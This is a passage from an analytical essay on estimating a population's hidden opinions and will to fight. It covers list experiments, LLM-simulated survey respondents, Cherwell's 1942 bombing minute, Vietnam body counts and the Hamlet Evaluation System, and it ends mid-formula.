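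The disguise probably drew out franker answers, but the analysts admitted that it had drawbacks. Their data recorded what an interviewer thought a villager had meant, in reply to a question the interviewer had phrased on the spot. They also expected many villagers to suspect a stranger who was so interested in the police. An AI system that labels recorded conversations also sorts what people say into categories, although its operators can at least keep the recordings and check them.

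People did criticise the government. Around six in ten of those who had contact with the National Police called them ineffective, and 59 per cent of the October sample said the Viet Cong could enter their hamlet at night. The system also passed one outside test of a kind the Morale Index never had. In August 1970 interviewers asked which tickets would win the Senate election, and the villagers' top three matched the result in order. However, predicting other people's votes is safer than admitting one's own.

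Other results seem to reflect fear. When interviewers asked how the war would end, 29 to 35 per cent of people in the last three months of the year predicted a military victory for Saigon. The share who predicted a Viet Cong victory rounded to zero in each month, among a little over a thousand people. The interviewers had a category for that answer, and it is hard to believe that fewer than one villager in 200 privately expected it. People probably thought it was dangerous to say so.

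The analysts also picked out 37 hamlets where teams had interviewed people both before and after a terrorist attack in or near them. They expected people to feel less secure afterwards, but 47 per cent said that security was better and 41 per cent that it was worse. Troops may have moved in after the attack, or people may have been afraid to say that they felt less secure. The analysts sensibly declined to draw a conclusion. If the second explanation is right, an attack could raise the measured sense of security by frightening people.

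The sample overrepresented hamlets with the middle security grade, C, which supplied 37 per cent of the people interviewed in October but held only 18 per cent of the rural population. Men made up about two-thirds of the interviewees. The analysts reweighted most of the monthly figures to correct the hamlet imbalance. Each topic had only about thirty respondents per province, so the provincial results were close to worthless.

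The questions interviewers asked mattered at least as much as their disguises. In *Implementing the Village System*, the historian Andrew Gawthorpe uses a separate series of reports by South Vietnamese inspectors, who also went into villages incognito but asked about particular burdens such as taxes, corruption and the draft. In July 1972 they asked 68 people in the province of Ba Xuyen whether they would join the army or let a relative join, and 15 were willing. A month later, 77 per cent of the Attitude System's rural sample called the same army effective against the communist offensive then under way. Both answers can be honest, since people may admire an army they would rather not serve in, but a government that needed recruits would have learned much more from the inspectors' question.

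### Questions that no single answer gives away

The Asia Foundation, which ran a large yearly survey in Afghanistan, asked people directly whether they sympathised with the Taliban. In 2019 about 85 per cent said they had no sympathy at all. Nobody could tell from these answers how many people had hidden their views out of caution. The Taliban took Kabul two years later, but that does not prove people had lied, since an army can capture a country that dislikes it.

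A list experiment protects people by asking only for a number. An interviewer reads three items to 500 villagers, say a farmers' group, a road-building scheme and the national government, and asks each villager how many they support, but not which. The average is 1.60. Another 500 villagers, chosen at random, hear the same list with the insurgents added as a fourth item. A villager who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether the insurgents are one of the two. The average in this group is 1.85. Because the groups differ only by chance, the extra 0.25 comes from the added item, so about 25 per cent of villagers support the insurgents.

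The protection makes the estimate less precise. If answers in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, the margin of error is 12 points either way, compared with less than 3 for a direct question to the same thousand people. Matching the direct question's precision would take more than 20,000 interviews. The method also works only if people count honestly and adding an item does not change their answers about the others.

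In early 2011 the political scientists Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai tried this on 2,754 men in 204 villages, in five mostly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan. The three ordinary items were President Karzai's government, a village development programme and local farmers. One group heard only these three, a second heard them with foreign forces added, and a third heard them with the Taliban added.

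| Number supported | Three items only | With foreign forces | With the Taliban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 188 | 174 | 0 |
| 1 | 265 | 278 | 433 |
| 2 | 265 | 260 | 287 |
| 3 | 200 | 182 | 198 |
| 4 | – | 24 | 0 |
| Average | 1.52 | 1.57 | 1.74 |

For foreign forces the difference in averages is 0.05, or 5 per cent support, with a margin of error of about ten points. For the Taliban it is 0.22, which would ordinarily mean 22 per cent support. But a man who answers "none" to the list with the Taliban on it reveals that he does not support them, and one who answers "four" reveals that he does. None of the 918 men who heard that list gave either answer, although 188 of those who heard only the ordinary items said they supported none of them. If a similar number in the Taliban group said "one" to be safe, that alone would raise the average by 0.20, even if none of them supported the Taliban. The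 result is therefore almost useless as a count of supporters, but it is very good evidence of how carefully people spoke about the Taliban.

The same survey included endorsement experiments, which ask about the subject even less directly. Interviewers described a policy, such as a plan to reform the prisons, and asked how people felt about it. Some people heard that the Taliban had proposed it, some that foreign forces had, and some heard no name. If people like the plan less when told that foreign forces proposed it, the drop reflects their feelings about foreign forces, which they never have to state. The experiments estimate how warmly people feel toward each side, not what percentage support it. They also work only if people don't already have a firm view of the policy.

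Lyall, Blair and Imai used these experiments in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013) and found that men harmed by foreign forces supported those forces less and the Taliban more, whereas harm from the Taliban did not increase support for foreign forces. When they later compared the two techniques, the results for foreign forces showed similar patterns, which is some reassurance that both were measuring a real attitude.

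Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub surveyed 3,000 Russians online in 2022 about the invasion of Ukraine. When asked directly, 71 per cent said they supported the war. A list experiment put support at 61 per cent, still a majority, so perhaps one in seven professed supporters was pretending.

The ten-point gap on the war may be partly an artefact of the method. Timothy Frye and colleagues ran list experiments on Vladimir Putin's popularity between late 2020 and mid-2022. Taken at face value, the results made him 10 to 20 points less popular than opinion polls did. The researchers then ran placebo experiments on topics where people had little to hide, and the lists still gave estimates that were too low, apparently because people undercount when a list gets longer. They could not be definite, but they thought Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. The gap on the war is no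 bigger than the errors they were worried about, so an estimate of hidden dissent needs a placebo test before anyone relies on it. Such an estimate also leaves out everyone who was too wary to take part.

### How a simulated respondent works

Researchers can question a language model without getting a visa or putting a respondent's imprisoned relatives at risk. The simplest way to simulate a respondent is to prompt the model with a description of a person (a conservative white woman, for instance), followed by the survey question and its possible answers. Repeating this many times, or with many descriptions, produces a table that looks like poll results.

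Researchers can also train the model on real answers, which is called fine-tuning. Holtdirk and colleagues, whose work on lopsided German samples came up earlier, turned each respondent in an election survey into a short description covering details such as age, education, religion, party loyalty and views on immigration. They then trained the model to give a higher probability to that person's actual vote as the next words. To predict vote shares, they used the probability the model gave to each of eight options, including not voting, instead of asking it for a single choice. They averaged these probabilities over everyone in the test group.

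Total variation distance, a common way to score a prediction, adds up the gaps between the predicted and real shares and halves the sum. If the real result is 50, 30 and 20 per cent and the model predicts 60, 30 and 10, the distance is 10 points, which means that 10 per cent of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real result.

A model can match the public's average answer and still badly misrepresent its opinions. If a fifth of the public gives each answer on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), a model that always answers 3 gets the average exactly right, but its total variation distance from the public's answers is 80 points. Stephen Taylor warned about this mistake in 1941, when he said that opposite opinions do not cancel out.

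Models that impersonate individuals do tend to make it. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 84 questions from an American survey of about 60,000 people. They asked each question in two ways for each of 20 groups defined by ideology, gender and race. The model either answered twenty times as a member of the group or estimated in a single reply how the group's answers would divide.

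The single estimate came closer to the group's real average in 73 per cent of the 1,680 cases, and on average its error was smaller by about 10 per cent of the answer scale. The methods differed even more in how well they reproduced the variety of answers. The impersonated individuals agreed with one another far too much, with a standard deviation that was 0.42 too low on average, compared with 0.04 too high for the direct estimates. Gong and colleagues also found that the direct method's errors varied fairly predictably with the group and the question, so a pollster could judge in advance where to trust it. The survey came out in March 2023 and the model's training data ran to October of that year, so the model may have been helped by having the survey in its training data.

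Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, looked for the cause inside the models. They compared the internal states of 500 simulated people at each layer as a model processed the same material. The states were well spread out in the middle layers but bunched together towards the end, which made people with different descriptions hard to tell apart. The researchers countered this by adding numerical vectors for traits such as religion and occupation to the internal states, along with random noise so that people with the same traits would differ. Across several open models, this made the answers more varied and closer to those in the World Values Survey, an international poll. However, the noise can create disagreement even when a population is not divided, and researchers need a real survey to know how much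 to add.

The German experiments show how far simulation depends on such data. Without training on survey answers, GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, predicted too many votes for parties at the extremes and hardly any non-voters. The untrained model was useful mainly when the researchers had less than about 5 per cent of the survey to train on. Between 5 and 40 per cent, the fine-tuned model beat both the untrained models and standard statistical methods. Above that, the statistical methods caught up. When the researchers removed party loyalty from the descriptions, every method became less accurate, and the untrained models declined most. This suggests that some of their apparent ability to predict votes came from the respondents' own answers to a closely related question.

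More recent models do better, but even the best of those that Bang and colleagues tested was worth only 49 respondents on recent polls. Where ordinary polling is possible, a simulation is most useful for trying out questions or filling in small groups. (Where anyone can join a poll online, AI agents may be answering it already.)

### Standing in for a survey that nobody can run

Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, makes the best case for doing without interviews. In early 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency began mass dismissals across American federal agencies, and researchers wanted to know whether it had targeted agencies seen as liberal. Experts surveyed afterwards would already know which agencies had been hit, which would bias their answers. The last suitable survey, of more than 1,500 federal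 executives, dated from 2014.

Wu used three models that their makers had released before the dismissals. Each model received every possible pair of 123 agencies, 7,503 pairs in all, three times over, with the question of which agency people perceived as more liberal. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, then turned the choices into a score for each agency:

log odds that agency *i* beats agency *j* = *λᵢ* − *λⱼ*

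If one agency's score is 1.1 higher than another's, a model should pick it about 75 per cent of the time. The scores had correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 with those from the 2014 survey. For every model's scores, agencies with a more liberal reputation were more likely to have had dismissals, even after Wu controlled for budget and staff numbers.

The models could do this because their training had stopped before the shock, so hindsight could not affect them as it affects people. Wu limits the method to cases where there is good reason to think the quality being measured matters, and where experts could have answered the question before the event but no longer can. Journalists, academics and politicians had also written at length about these agencies' reputations, so Wu was recovering an opinion that many people had already published. Some of that writing may have discussed the 2014 scores themselves.

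### Opinions that nobody recorded

A censored population fails Wu's second condition if nobody could safely have asked it the question before the crisis either. A model would then have to learn from what people were willing to say. If it were fine-tuned on answers to direct questions in Russia, it would learn to reproduce the 71 per cent who say they support the war, and it would score almost perfectly against the next direct poll. If private support is really 61 per cent, the model's estimate would be ten points too high, and its score would make the error harder to notice.

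Training the model on protected answers would be better in principle, but a list experiment gives only group averages, not what any one person thinks. Dividing 3,000 people into 20 groups leaves 75 on each side of every comparison, so the margin of error for a single group would be about 32 points. A government could reduce it with a much larger list experiment, but it would then have a good survey and less need of the model.

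Models are also trained on many texts about closed societies. Much of the candid material comes from refugees, exiles and defectors, and much of the rest from foreigners. A model's answer about what people in such a country secretly think therefore draws on a sample with the same bias as RAND's prisoners, and nobody chose or counted the people in it. The answer may also rest on analogy with dictatorships that fell, where historians could compare the old police reports with what people said once they were free. This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis if the analyst gives a range. If stated opposition is 20 per cent and the share of opponents who admit it could be anywhere from a quarter to four-fifths, private opposition is somewhere between 25 and 80 per cent. A single figure of 52 per cent omits the width of that range, which is most of what the operator needs to know.

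If people could speak more freely before a crackdown, a model trained before it might preserve opinions they have since deleted or stopped expressing. The model could help reconstruct what they thought before the war, but not how the war changed their minds. To check its estimates of current opinion, someone would have to wait until people could speak safely and then ask what they had believed, as the Americans did in Germany, where hindsight caused problems.

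## Inferring will from damage and deaths

Some indicators avoid the problem of frightened or missing respondents by not consulting the population at all. An analyst counts something physical, such as ruined houses or dead soldiers, and assumes a rate at which it wears people down:

loss of will = damage × loss of will per unit of damage

Better reconnaissance can improve the estimate of damage, but the rate used to convert damage into an effect on morale is a claim about how people react, and governments have often adopted one without measuring it. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force in the 1920s, put the "moral" effect of bombing at twenty times its material effect. *War on fear* (Burney, 2012), a history of British research on civilian fear, reports that historians regard this ratio as baseless. The ratio still came up regularly in high-level discussions of air power, even in the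 first years of the Second World War.

### Lord Cherwell's arithmetic

On 30 March 1942 Churchill's chief scientific adviser, the physicist Frederick Lindemann, Lord Cherwell, sent him a short minute with what Cherwell called a simple method of estimating what bombing could do to Germany. The Air Staff had directed its bombers against German towns in February, but the Admiralty wanted long-range aircraft for the war at sea, and critics in Parliament doubted that the offensive had achieved much.

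1. One ton of bombs on a built-up area demolishes 20 to 40 houses and makes 100 to 200 people homeless. Cherwell took this from German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other towns.
2. Each new bomber flies about 14 missions before it is lost and carries about 3 tons each time. That makes 42 tons, which he rounded to 40.
3. Each bomber therefore makes 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
4. Britain expects to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs land on built-up areas, that is 10,000 × 40 × ½, or 200,000 tons.
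5. Germany's 58 towns of more than 100,000 people had over 22 million inhabitants in 1938, about a third of the population. The bombs would make the great majority of them homeless.

At the lower rate of 100 people per ton, 200,000 tons would make 20 million people homeless, or nine in ten of the inhabitants, which is possible. At the higher rate, the total is 40 million, almost twice as many people as lived in the towns. Cherwell ignored that a bomb falling on ruins makes nobody homeless. If each ton instead destroys a fixed proportion of the houses still standing, the same load makes between 60 and 84 per cent of the inhabitants homeless, or 13 to 18 million people. That would still have been a catastrophe, so this error alone does not refute his argument.

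Sir Henry Tizard, another of the government's scientific advisers, disputed the inputs to Cherwell's estimate. He expected Bomber Command to receive 7,000 aircraft rather than 10,000. He pointed out that if every bomber flew until it was lost, the force would end the period no larger than it began, so the RAF could not plan on 14 missions per bomber. He thought at most a quarter of the bombs would hit their targets. That left 50,000 tons of bombs on target, which at Cherwell's rate would make 5 to 10 million people homeless.

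Cherwell argued in a few sentences that making people homeless would break their morale. He wrote that investigation seemed to show that people minded losing their homes more than having friends or even relatives killed. After the war, however, the Bombing Survey found that death or injury in the family was the best predictor of low morale in Germany. Cherwell added that Hull had shown signs of strain with only a tenth of its houses demolished, and that Britain could do ten times as much harm to each of the 58 towns. He concluded, "There seems little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people."

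The evidence for that sentence was strain in a town that had lost 10 per cent of its houses. Cherwell predicted collapse in towns that would lose nearly all of them, but nobody had seen a town's spirit break, so he could not know where the breaking point lay, or whether there was one. He was also extrapolating from the British, and six months earlier Stephen Taylor of Home Intelligence had judged that nothing short of extermination could defeat them.

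Tizard accepted that the bombing would do great harm. He thought the 50,000 tons in his estimate might do three or four times as much damage as the Germans had done in Hull and Birmingham, but would not be decisive unless Germany was also failing in Russia. Cherwell replied that he had used round figures partly to save Churchill the arithmetic, and that even on Tizard's numbers the effect would be "catastrophic". The two men now disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would make Germans give up, and neither had data on that. In April the government asked a judge, Mr Justice Singleton, to assess what bombing would achieve. He reported in May that he could not even establish whether the German raids had seriously damaged morale in Britain.

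### The survey of Hull and Birmingham

Cherwell's figures drew on research that the anatomist Solly Zuckerman and the physicist J. D. Bernal did for the Ministry of Home Security. Zuckerman recalled suggesting Hull and Birmingham to Cherwell as places to study in August 1941, partly because officials had almost complete records of the bombs dropped there. Between November 1941 and January 1942, his team interviewed about 900 people in Hull, mainly dock workers chosen at random.

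According to Burney, Zuckerman distrusted what people said about their feelings. The psychiatrist on his team, Russell Fraser, therefore asked about sleep, drinking, smoking and physical symptoms rather than how frightened people had been. Raids came at night, so Fraser counted people who were abnormally anxious during the day as neurotic. The team also collected hundreds of schoolchildren's essays about the raids, but most remained unread.

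Cherwell wrote his minute nine days before the survey's final report, *Quantitative study of the total effects of air-raids* (1942), of 8 April. The file *Casualty survey reports by SZ and J.D. Bernal* (1942), in the Zuckerman Archive, lists drafts dated 13 March and 2 April. Zuckerman and Bernal described interference with work and morale as low in their *Note on the sociological effect of the air raids on Birmingham* (1942), dated 7 April, according to the archive's summary. Birmingham had lost about 2,000 people, or 0.2 per cent of its population.

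The report stated in capital letters that there was no evidence of a breakdown of morale at the intensity of raiding either town had experienced. Many people in Hull had left the city each night to sleep elsewhere, which newspapers and officials had treated as a sign of failing nerve. Zuckerman and Bernal called this "trekking" a considered response to the situation. They acknowledged alarm and anxiety during raids, so Cherwell's phrase "signs of strain" does not contradict them, but he left out their main finding that the strain had not led to panic or collapse.

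In his autobiography, Zuckerman insisted that Cherwell's conclusion was "the very reverse of what we had stated". That is fair to the report's findings, but its last sentence helped Cherwell's case by estimating that a complete breakdown of a town's life and work would probably require raiding about five times greater than anything Britain had experienced. Burney found the same sentence in the earlier drafts, with a blank where the number would go.

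Cherwell promised ten times the harm done to Hull, which is above the report's threshold, while Tizard expected three or four times, which is below it. The comparison is not exact, because the report referred to the intensity of raids and to whether a town could keep working, and a town can stop working while its people still want to fight. But if anyone had used the report to choose between the two men, they would have relied on a threshold that was not based on any observation. When someone later asked Zuckerman whether large or small bombs were better for breaking morale, he found "no real facts" in his files to settle the question.

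The argument was still going in 1961, when C. P. Snow published a book on the quarrel between Cherwell and Tizard. That April, Bernal wrote to *The Times* and exchanged letters with Zuckerman. The letters are in the Zuckerman Archive's file of *Casualty surveys on air raids in Birmingham and Hull*, and the catalogue entry refers to operations against German towns as resulting from the findings. Historians still disagree about how much the minute mattered, because the RAF was already committed to bombing towns when Cherwell wrote it.

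### A rate that researchers did measure

Members of the same research effort later measured how raids affected people's work. *The Economic and Social Effects of the German Air Attacks on Certain British Cities* (McKeown, Yates and Allen, 1949), a Home Office report, describes thirteen house-to-house surveys in eleven towns. For every 1 per cent of a town's houses that bombs destroyed, the average worker lost 0.4 of a day's work in the next three weeks and about one day over two years.

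Cherwell needed this kind of figure, and it shows how risky his extrapolation was. If a tenth of the houses are destroyed, the average worker loses four of the 17 working days in those three weeks. If all the houses are destroyed, as Cherwell's tenfold increase implies, the same rate gives 40 lost days out of 17. A rate measured in lightly and moderately damaged towns therefore cannot hold for a town in ruins, and the data from those towns could not show what the rate there would be.

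McKeown and colleagues treated absence from work as a possible sign of low morale only when it exceeded what house damage explained, because people who had lost their homes needed time to find somewhere to live. Three towns had such an excess, and observers at the time had noted a temporary drop in morale in each. Trekkers missed no more work than people who slept at home in undamaged houses, which supports Zuckerman and Bernal's view of them.

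The researchers also grew wary of local officials' estimates of how close a town had come to breaking. Officials tended to say that a few more nights of raiding would have created an impossible situation, whether the raids had lasted days or weeks. Hull went through far more than a few more nights. *Britain's Ordeal*, a 1944 newspaper article, reported that bombing had made 152,000 people in the city homeless, about half its population. Many must have returned once their homes were repaired, so this was a milder test than the one Cherwell planned for Germany, but it was much harsher than the damage he had extrapolated from.

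### The body count and the crossover point

In Vietnam, American commanders counted enemy dead rather than ruined houses. General William Westmoreland, who led American forces there from 1964 to 1968, devised a strategy of attrition. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The In-Country War* explains that the strategy was based on the assumption that American forces could win in the South by inflicting more casualties than the enemy was prepared to withstand. Units reported the number of enemy dead after each action, and the total was called the body count.

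Westmoreland was looking for the *crossover point*, at which the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them:

change in enemy strength = men recruited or sent south − men killed, captured or induced to leave

*Crossover Points*, an online annex, cites notes of a discussion on 27 April 1967 at which Westmoreland talked to President Johnson about troop increases and attrition. Johnson asked whether the enemy could also add divisions, and where it would all end. The formula cannot be used to answer these questions because it treats the number of replacements as fixed, when Hanoi could raise it.

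Some officers hoped that North Vietnam would run out of young men. Mueller (1980), in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, notes that Pentagon analysts thought this physically impossible. A rough calculation supports their view. If 1 per cent of a population of 20 million are men reaching military age each year, the army can draw on 200,000 new men, well above the 50,000 to 60,000 communist battle deaths a year that Mueller estimates.

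The strategy could therefore work only if Hanoi decided that the war was not worth the losses. In Mueller's account, all the American hopes rested on this assumption. The Americans hoped that the enemy would fade away, as guerrillas had in Greece and Malaya, that it would accept a settlement, as the communist side had in Korea, or that the Soviet Union would tire of the cost and press Hanoi to stop. Officials knew they were guessing. At the end of 1965, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, put the chance of success by early 1967 at fifty-fifty. *The 1966 Honolulu Conference and the Shape of the Vietnam War* (2019) quotes a columnist of the time who found no responsible general in the Pentagon willing to predict victory within five years.

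Hanoi also had considerable control over its losses, because its troops could often choose when to fight. Suppose it replaces 8,000 men a month and loses 10,000, so its army shrinks by 2,000. If its commanders avoid a third of the battles, losses fall to about 6,700 and the army grows by 1,300. An analyst might take the lower body count as a sign that the enemy is exhausted.

### How accurate was the count?

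Officers whose careers depended on the body count inflated it, but it is hard to say by how much. Mueller describes a study of 70 captured documents that confirmed the 1966 count to within 1.8 per cent. When the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office reviewed the same documents, it concluded that the count was at least 30 per cent too high. The count also missed some deaths, because the enemy hid its dead and nobody could count everyone killed by bombing and artillery.

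Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, makes the strongest case for the body count. He argues that artillery and bombing caused the largest share of reported deaths, and that assessors treated these deaths more cautiously than infantry patrols did. Headquarters' total, he says, was probably off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent. He thinks the serious mistakes were underestimating how many casualties Hanoi would accept and how far it could control its losses.

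Figures for the allied side were also unreliable, so comparisons of the two sides' strength and losses had errors in both sets of figures. *The War in Numbers* explains that South Vietnamese commanders listed nonexistent soldiers in order to pocket the pay. Westmoreland thought these "ghosts" might make up 10 per cent of the forces' nominal strength, and John Paul Vann, an American adviser, thought 20. In late 1967 the American command found that it had been seriously understating South Vietnamese combat deaths since at least the beginning of 1966.

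### Mueller's search for the breaking point

Mueller asked how unusual Hanoi's endurance was. The official total was 950,765 communist soldiers killed between 1965 and 1974. He thought this too high and settled on 500,000 to 600,000, partly because the North Vietnamese commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, had already confirmed a figure of half a million to the journalist Oriana Fallaci in 1969. He estimated the population behind the war effort at 20 million, counting the 16 million people of North Vietnam and those in the South he judged to be on its side. The deaths therefore came to 2.5 to 3 per cent of that population.

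He compared this with a dataset of 100 international wars since 1816, compiled by J. David Singer and Melvin Small. These are some of the figures:

| Side and war | Battle deaths as a share of pre-war population | How the war ended for that side |
|---|---|---|
| Paraguay, Chaco War | 5.6% | Won |
| Soviet Union, Second World War | 4.4% | Won |
| Germany, Second World War | 4.4% | Fought until enemy armies occupied it |
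| France, First World War | 3.3% | Won |
| Vietnamese communists | 2.5–3% | Won |
| Germany, First World War | 2.7% | Sought an armistice |
| Japan, Second World War | 1.4% | Surrendered before an invasion |
| China and North Korea, Korean War | under 0.2% | Accepted an armistice |

Very few of the hundreds of participants had lost as much as 2 per cent of their population, and most of those that did were fighting for survival in the world wars. Mueller concluded that American leaders had made a reasonable mistake about Hanoi. He thought the breaking point might have been only slightly higher, at 4 or 5 per cent, or close to extermination.

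Mueller's estimate of the losses may be too low. If Askonas is right that the official count was at most 20 per cent too high, roughly 800,000 communist soldiers died, or about 4 per cent of the population figure Mueller used. That rate would be close to those of Germany and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and would make the communists' endurance even more remarkable.

The table gives less support to the American hope than Mueller suggests. A state that lost 1 per cent of its people and then made peace did not necessarily stop because of the deaths. Many wars end because one side has captured what it wanted or can no longer defend itself. Mueller says that Japan surrendered as evidence mounted that invasion would bring defeat, and that its war was not mainly one of attrition. In this table, some sides stopped after losing under 0.2, 1.4 and 2.7 per cent of their people, while others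 fought on past 3 and 4 per cent, so there is no single percentage at which states give up.

Single battles show a similar pattern. The Dupuy Institute's *Battle Outcomes* (2017) cites a 1987 article in which Robert McQuie examined 80 engagements fought between 1941 and 1982. He concluded that casualties, real or perceived, were only occasionally a factor when commanders broke off an unsuccessful battle. War game designers, however, often assume that a unit will stop fighting once its casualties reach a set fraction.

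The political scientist Richard Betts objected in a reply published with Mueller's article that it described only one side of a contest. Hanoi wanted to unify what it saw as its own country, while the United States had much less at stake. Betts argued that both governments adjusted their aims as their hopes of success changed, so Hanoi's limit could not be separated from Washington's. If he is right, the number of deaths a government will accept depends on what it is fighting for and how soon it expects the enemy to give up, and is not a fixed property of its people.

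Hanoi also had a theory of its enemy's breaking point. Ho Chi Minh predicted that the Americans would kill ten of his soldiers for every one they lost, and that the Americans would tire first. Mueller estimates that 11 to 13 communist soldiers died for each American, although South Vietnamese troops killed many of those soldiers. Ho was right about who would tire, and he may have understood American politics better than Westmoreland understood Hanoi's. But he could not have shown in advance that his prediction was right.

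### What attrition achieved

Westmoreland's defenders object to the idea that he fought the war by counting corpses. Askonas notes that Westmoreland's headquarters received more than 180 different measures and that he knew the body count's limitations. According to History News Network, his plan also included defending towns, strengthening the South Vietnamese army and rebuilding the countryside. Askonas adds that much of the fighting was against large, well-equipped units, and that Westmoreland thought pacification would fail unless those units were destroyed first. The number of enemy soldiers killed was useful for that purpose.

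Attrition did weaken those units. Mueller quotes an American officer who describes how casualties put communist battalions and brigades out of combat for months. Betts writes that the Tet offensive of 1968 decimated the Viet Cong's political organisation and military units in the South, so northern regulars had to take over almost all the large-scale fighting. Afterwards, more of the population was out of the Viet Cong's reach and the roads were safer.

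This is a substantial military result, and a commander could reasonably have wanted to measure it, but it was not evidence about whether Hanoi would stop. The North Vietnamese replaced their losses, avoided large battles while American troops went home, and attacked again in 1972. The body count might have been a fair guide to how many battalions could fight the next month, but a poor one to whether Hanoi's leaders would still be sending them five years later.

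### Satellites, prices and event counts

Software can now do much of the counting. Image-recognition software compares satellite pictures from before and after an attack to estimate how many buildings it destroyed. Other software tracks food prices and exchange rates, measures how brightly a city is lit at night, or counts attacks and protests in news reports. Drone video can often confirm a soldier's death more reliably than a patrol under fire could. These data can cover places pollsters can't reach, and they are good evidence of hardship or military loss. But to turn them into an indicator of collective will, a designer still needs to know the rate at which hardship or losses change that will.

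Suppose that each tenth of a city's homes destroyed lowers the share of people who want to fight on by between zero and five points. If an analyst knows only that 20 to 40 per cent of homes have been destroyed, support could have fallen by 0 to 20 points. If a satellite survey narrows the damage estimate to between 29 and 31 per cent, the range for the fall in support is still 0 to 15.5 points. An exact count of 30 per cent would narrow it only to 0 to 15, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about how much each tenth destroyed lowers support.

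A machine-learning model can estimate the rate from past cases, but only if someone has recorded both the damage and its effect on people. Adena and colleagues had both for Germany, with bomb tonnage as the record of damage and treason trials as the record of its effect. Using their rate for another country assumes that people there would respond as those Germans did, and newer pictures of the damage cannot test that assumption.

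The rate can also change within a single country. Iranians protested in December 2025 but not in large numbers during the war that followed, although Mossad officials had expected economic distress to make them protest. An analyst could have seen from prices that Iranians were suffering in both periods, but not how much more dangerous it had become to protest after the killings in January, or how a foreign attack had changed people's view of their own government.

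Inferring will from damage can also get the direction of change wrong. From October 2022 Russia bombarded Ukraine's power stations, and the country became much darker in night-time satellite images. An index that treated lost light as lost will would have shown Ukrainians' will weakening. Yet in the KIIS polls, opposition to giving up territory was five points higher near the end of that winter than in the previous May. Gallup's later polls suggest that hardship may eventually have worn people down, but the darkness of the first winter would have predicted the timing poorly.

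Ukraine is one of the few places where researchers could measure such a rate during a war, because pollsters still work there. Researchers could compare damage with poll answers region by region and check whether the relationship held from year to year. They would also have to follow people who had moved away, which the Bombing Survey could do only in part.

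## Scoring hamlets: the Hamlet Evaluation System

Body counts could not tell American commanders who ran a village, so they used the Hamlet Evaluation System, a monthly rating of the countryside that McNamara had asked for in 1966. It resembles an AI indicator more closely than any other measure of the period does, because it reduced many kinds of evidence about thousands of places to one score for each, and after 1970 a computer did most of the scoring.

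### From a worksheet to a percentage

American officers advised the South Vietnamese chiefs of about 220 districts. Once a month, each adviser filled in a worksheet for every hamlet in the district. A district could have fewer than forty hamlets or more than eighty. The worksheet had 18 indicators in six groups of three. Three groups covered security: the Viet Cong's military activity; their political activity; and the forces defending the hamlet. The other three covered development: local government; health, education and welfare; and the economy.

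For each indicator the adviser chose one of five descriptions, graded from A (best) to E (worst). The guide that the US National Archives supplies with the surviving computer files, NARA's *List of Scanned Documentation*, describes a typical hamlet at each grade. In shortened form:

| Grade | Points | Viet Cong activity | Government and services |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Remnants driven out, no incidents | At least 90% of children in primary school, economic programmes well advanced |
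| B | 4 | Only desperate raids possible, no incidents in the hamlet that month | Elected hamlet chief, trained medic and midwife within reach |
| C | 3 | Sniping and mines on the roads to the hamlet | Officials usually stay overnight, full-time schooling |
| D | 2 | Guerrillas active in the hamlet at night, some terrorism and taxation | Some schooling, scheduled visits by medical teams |
| E | 1 | Attacks and ambushes | Officials usually present only by day, no health or education programmes |

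Advisers did not grade a hamlet that the Viet Cong controlled. They simply marked it V.

Provincial staff reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon, where clerks punched the answers onto cards and a computer added up the points for the 18 answers. A total of 81 to 90 made the hamlet an A, 63 to 80 a B, 45 to 62 a C, 27 to 44 a D, and anything lower an E. Officials called A, B and C hamlets "relatively secure", and the national percentage was the share of the population living in them.

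Because the computer added up all 18 answers, good schools could offset guerrilla activity in a hamlet's score. In the guide's example, a hamlet gets three As, four Bs and two Cs for security, and two Cs, four Ds and three Es for development. The total is 54 points, which makes it a C. If the two sets of grades are swapped, the total is still 54 and the hamlet still counts as relatively secure, even though it now has good services and guerrillas who come at night. The computer stored separate scores for security and development, but the two hamlets looked the same to anyone who saw only the overall percentage.

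The percentage could also rise without any hamlet improving. Suppose 60,000 of a province's 100,000 people live in A, B and C hamlets. If 10,000 of the others flee the fighting and settle in the provincial capital, the percentage rises from 60 to 70.

### Do the advisers agree with anyone else?

In 1967 the military command assigned the Army Concept Team in Vietnam, an evaluation unit, to test the new system. The team hired the Simulmatics Corporation, which had simulated American voters by computer for John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign. In *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) set out to measure the system's reliability, not its validity, because they had no independent record of the true state of pacification.

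From August 1967 the researchers interviewed advisers in 40 districts and promised them anonymity. Students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets across 28 of these districts. Analysts then read the interviews and graded each hamlet three times by the system's own criteria, once from the villagers' answers, once from the hamlet chief's, and once using their own judgement of both. The table shows how closely each set of grades matched the adviser's. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

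| Compared with the adviser's ratings | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers' answers | 0.07 | – | – |
| Hamlet chiefs' answers | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Analysts' judgement | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

Percentages of agreement look much better than this. Advisers and villagers were within one letter grade of each other in 68.9 per cent of hamlets. But Pool and colleagues also worked out how often they would have been that close by luck, given how often each group used each grade, and the answer was 66.8 per cent. A common way to allow for luck is to ask how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

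(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (100 − chance agreement)

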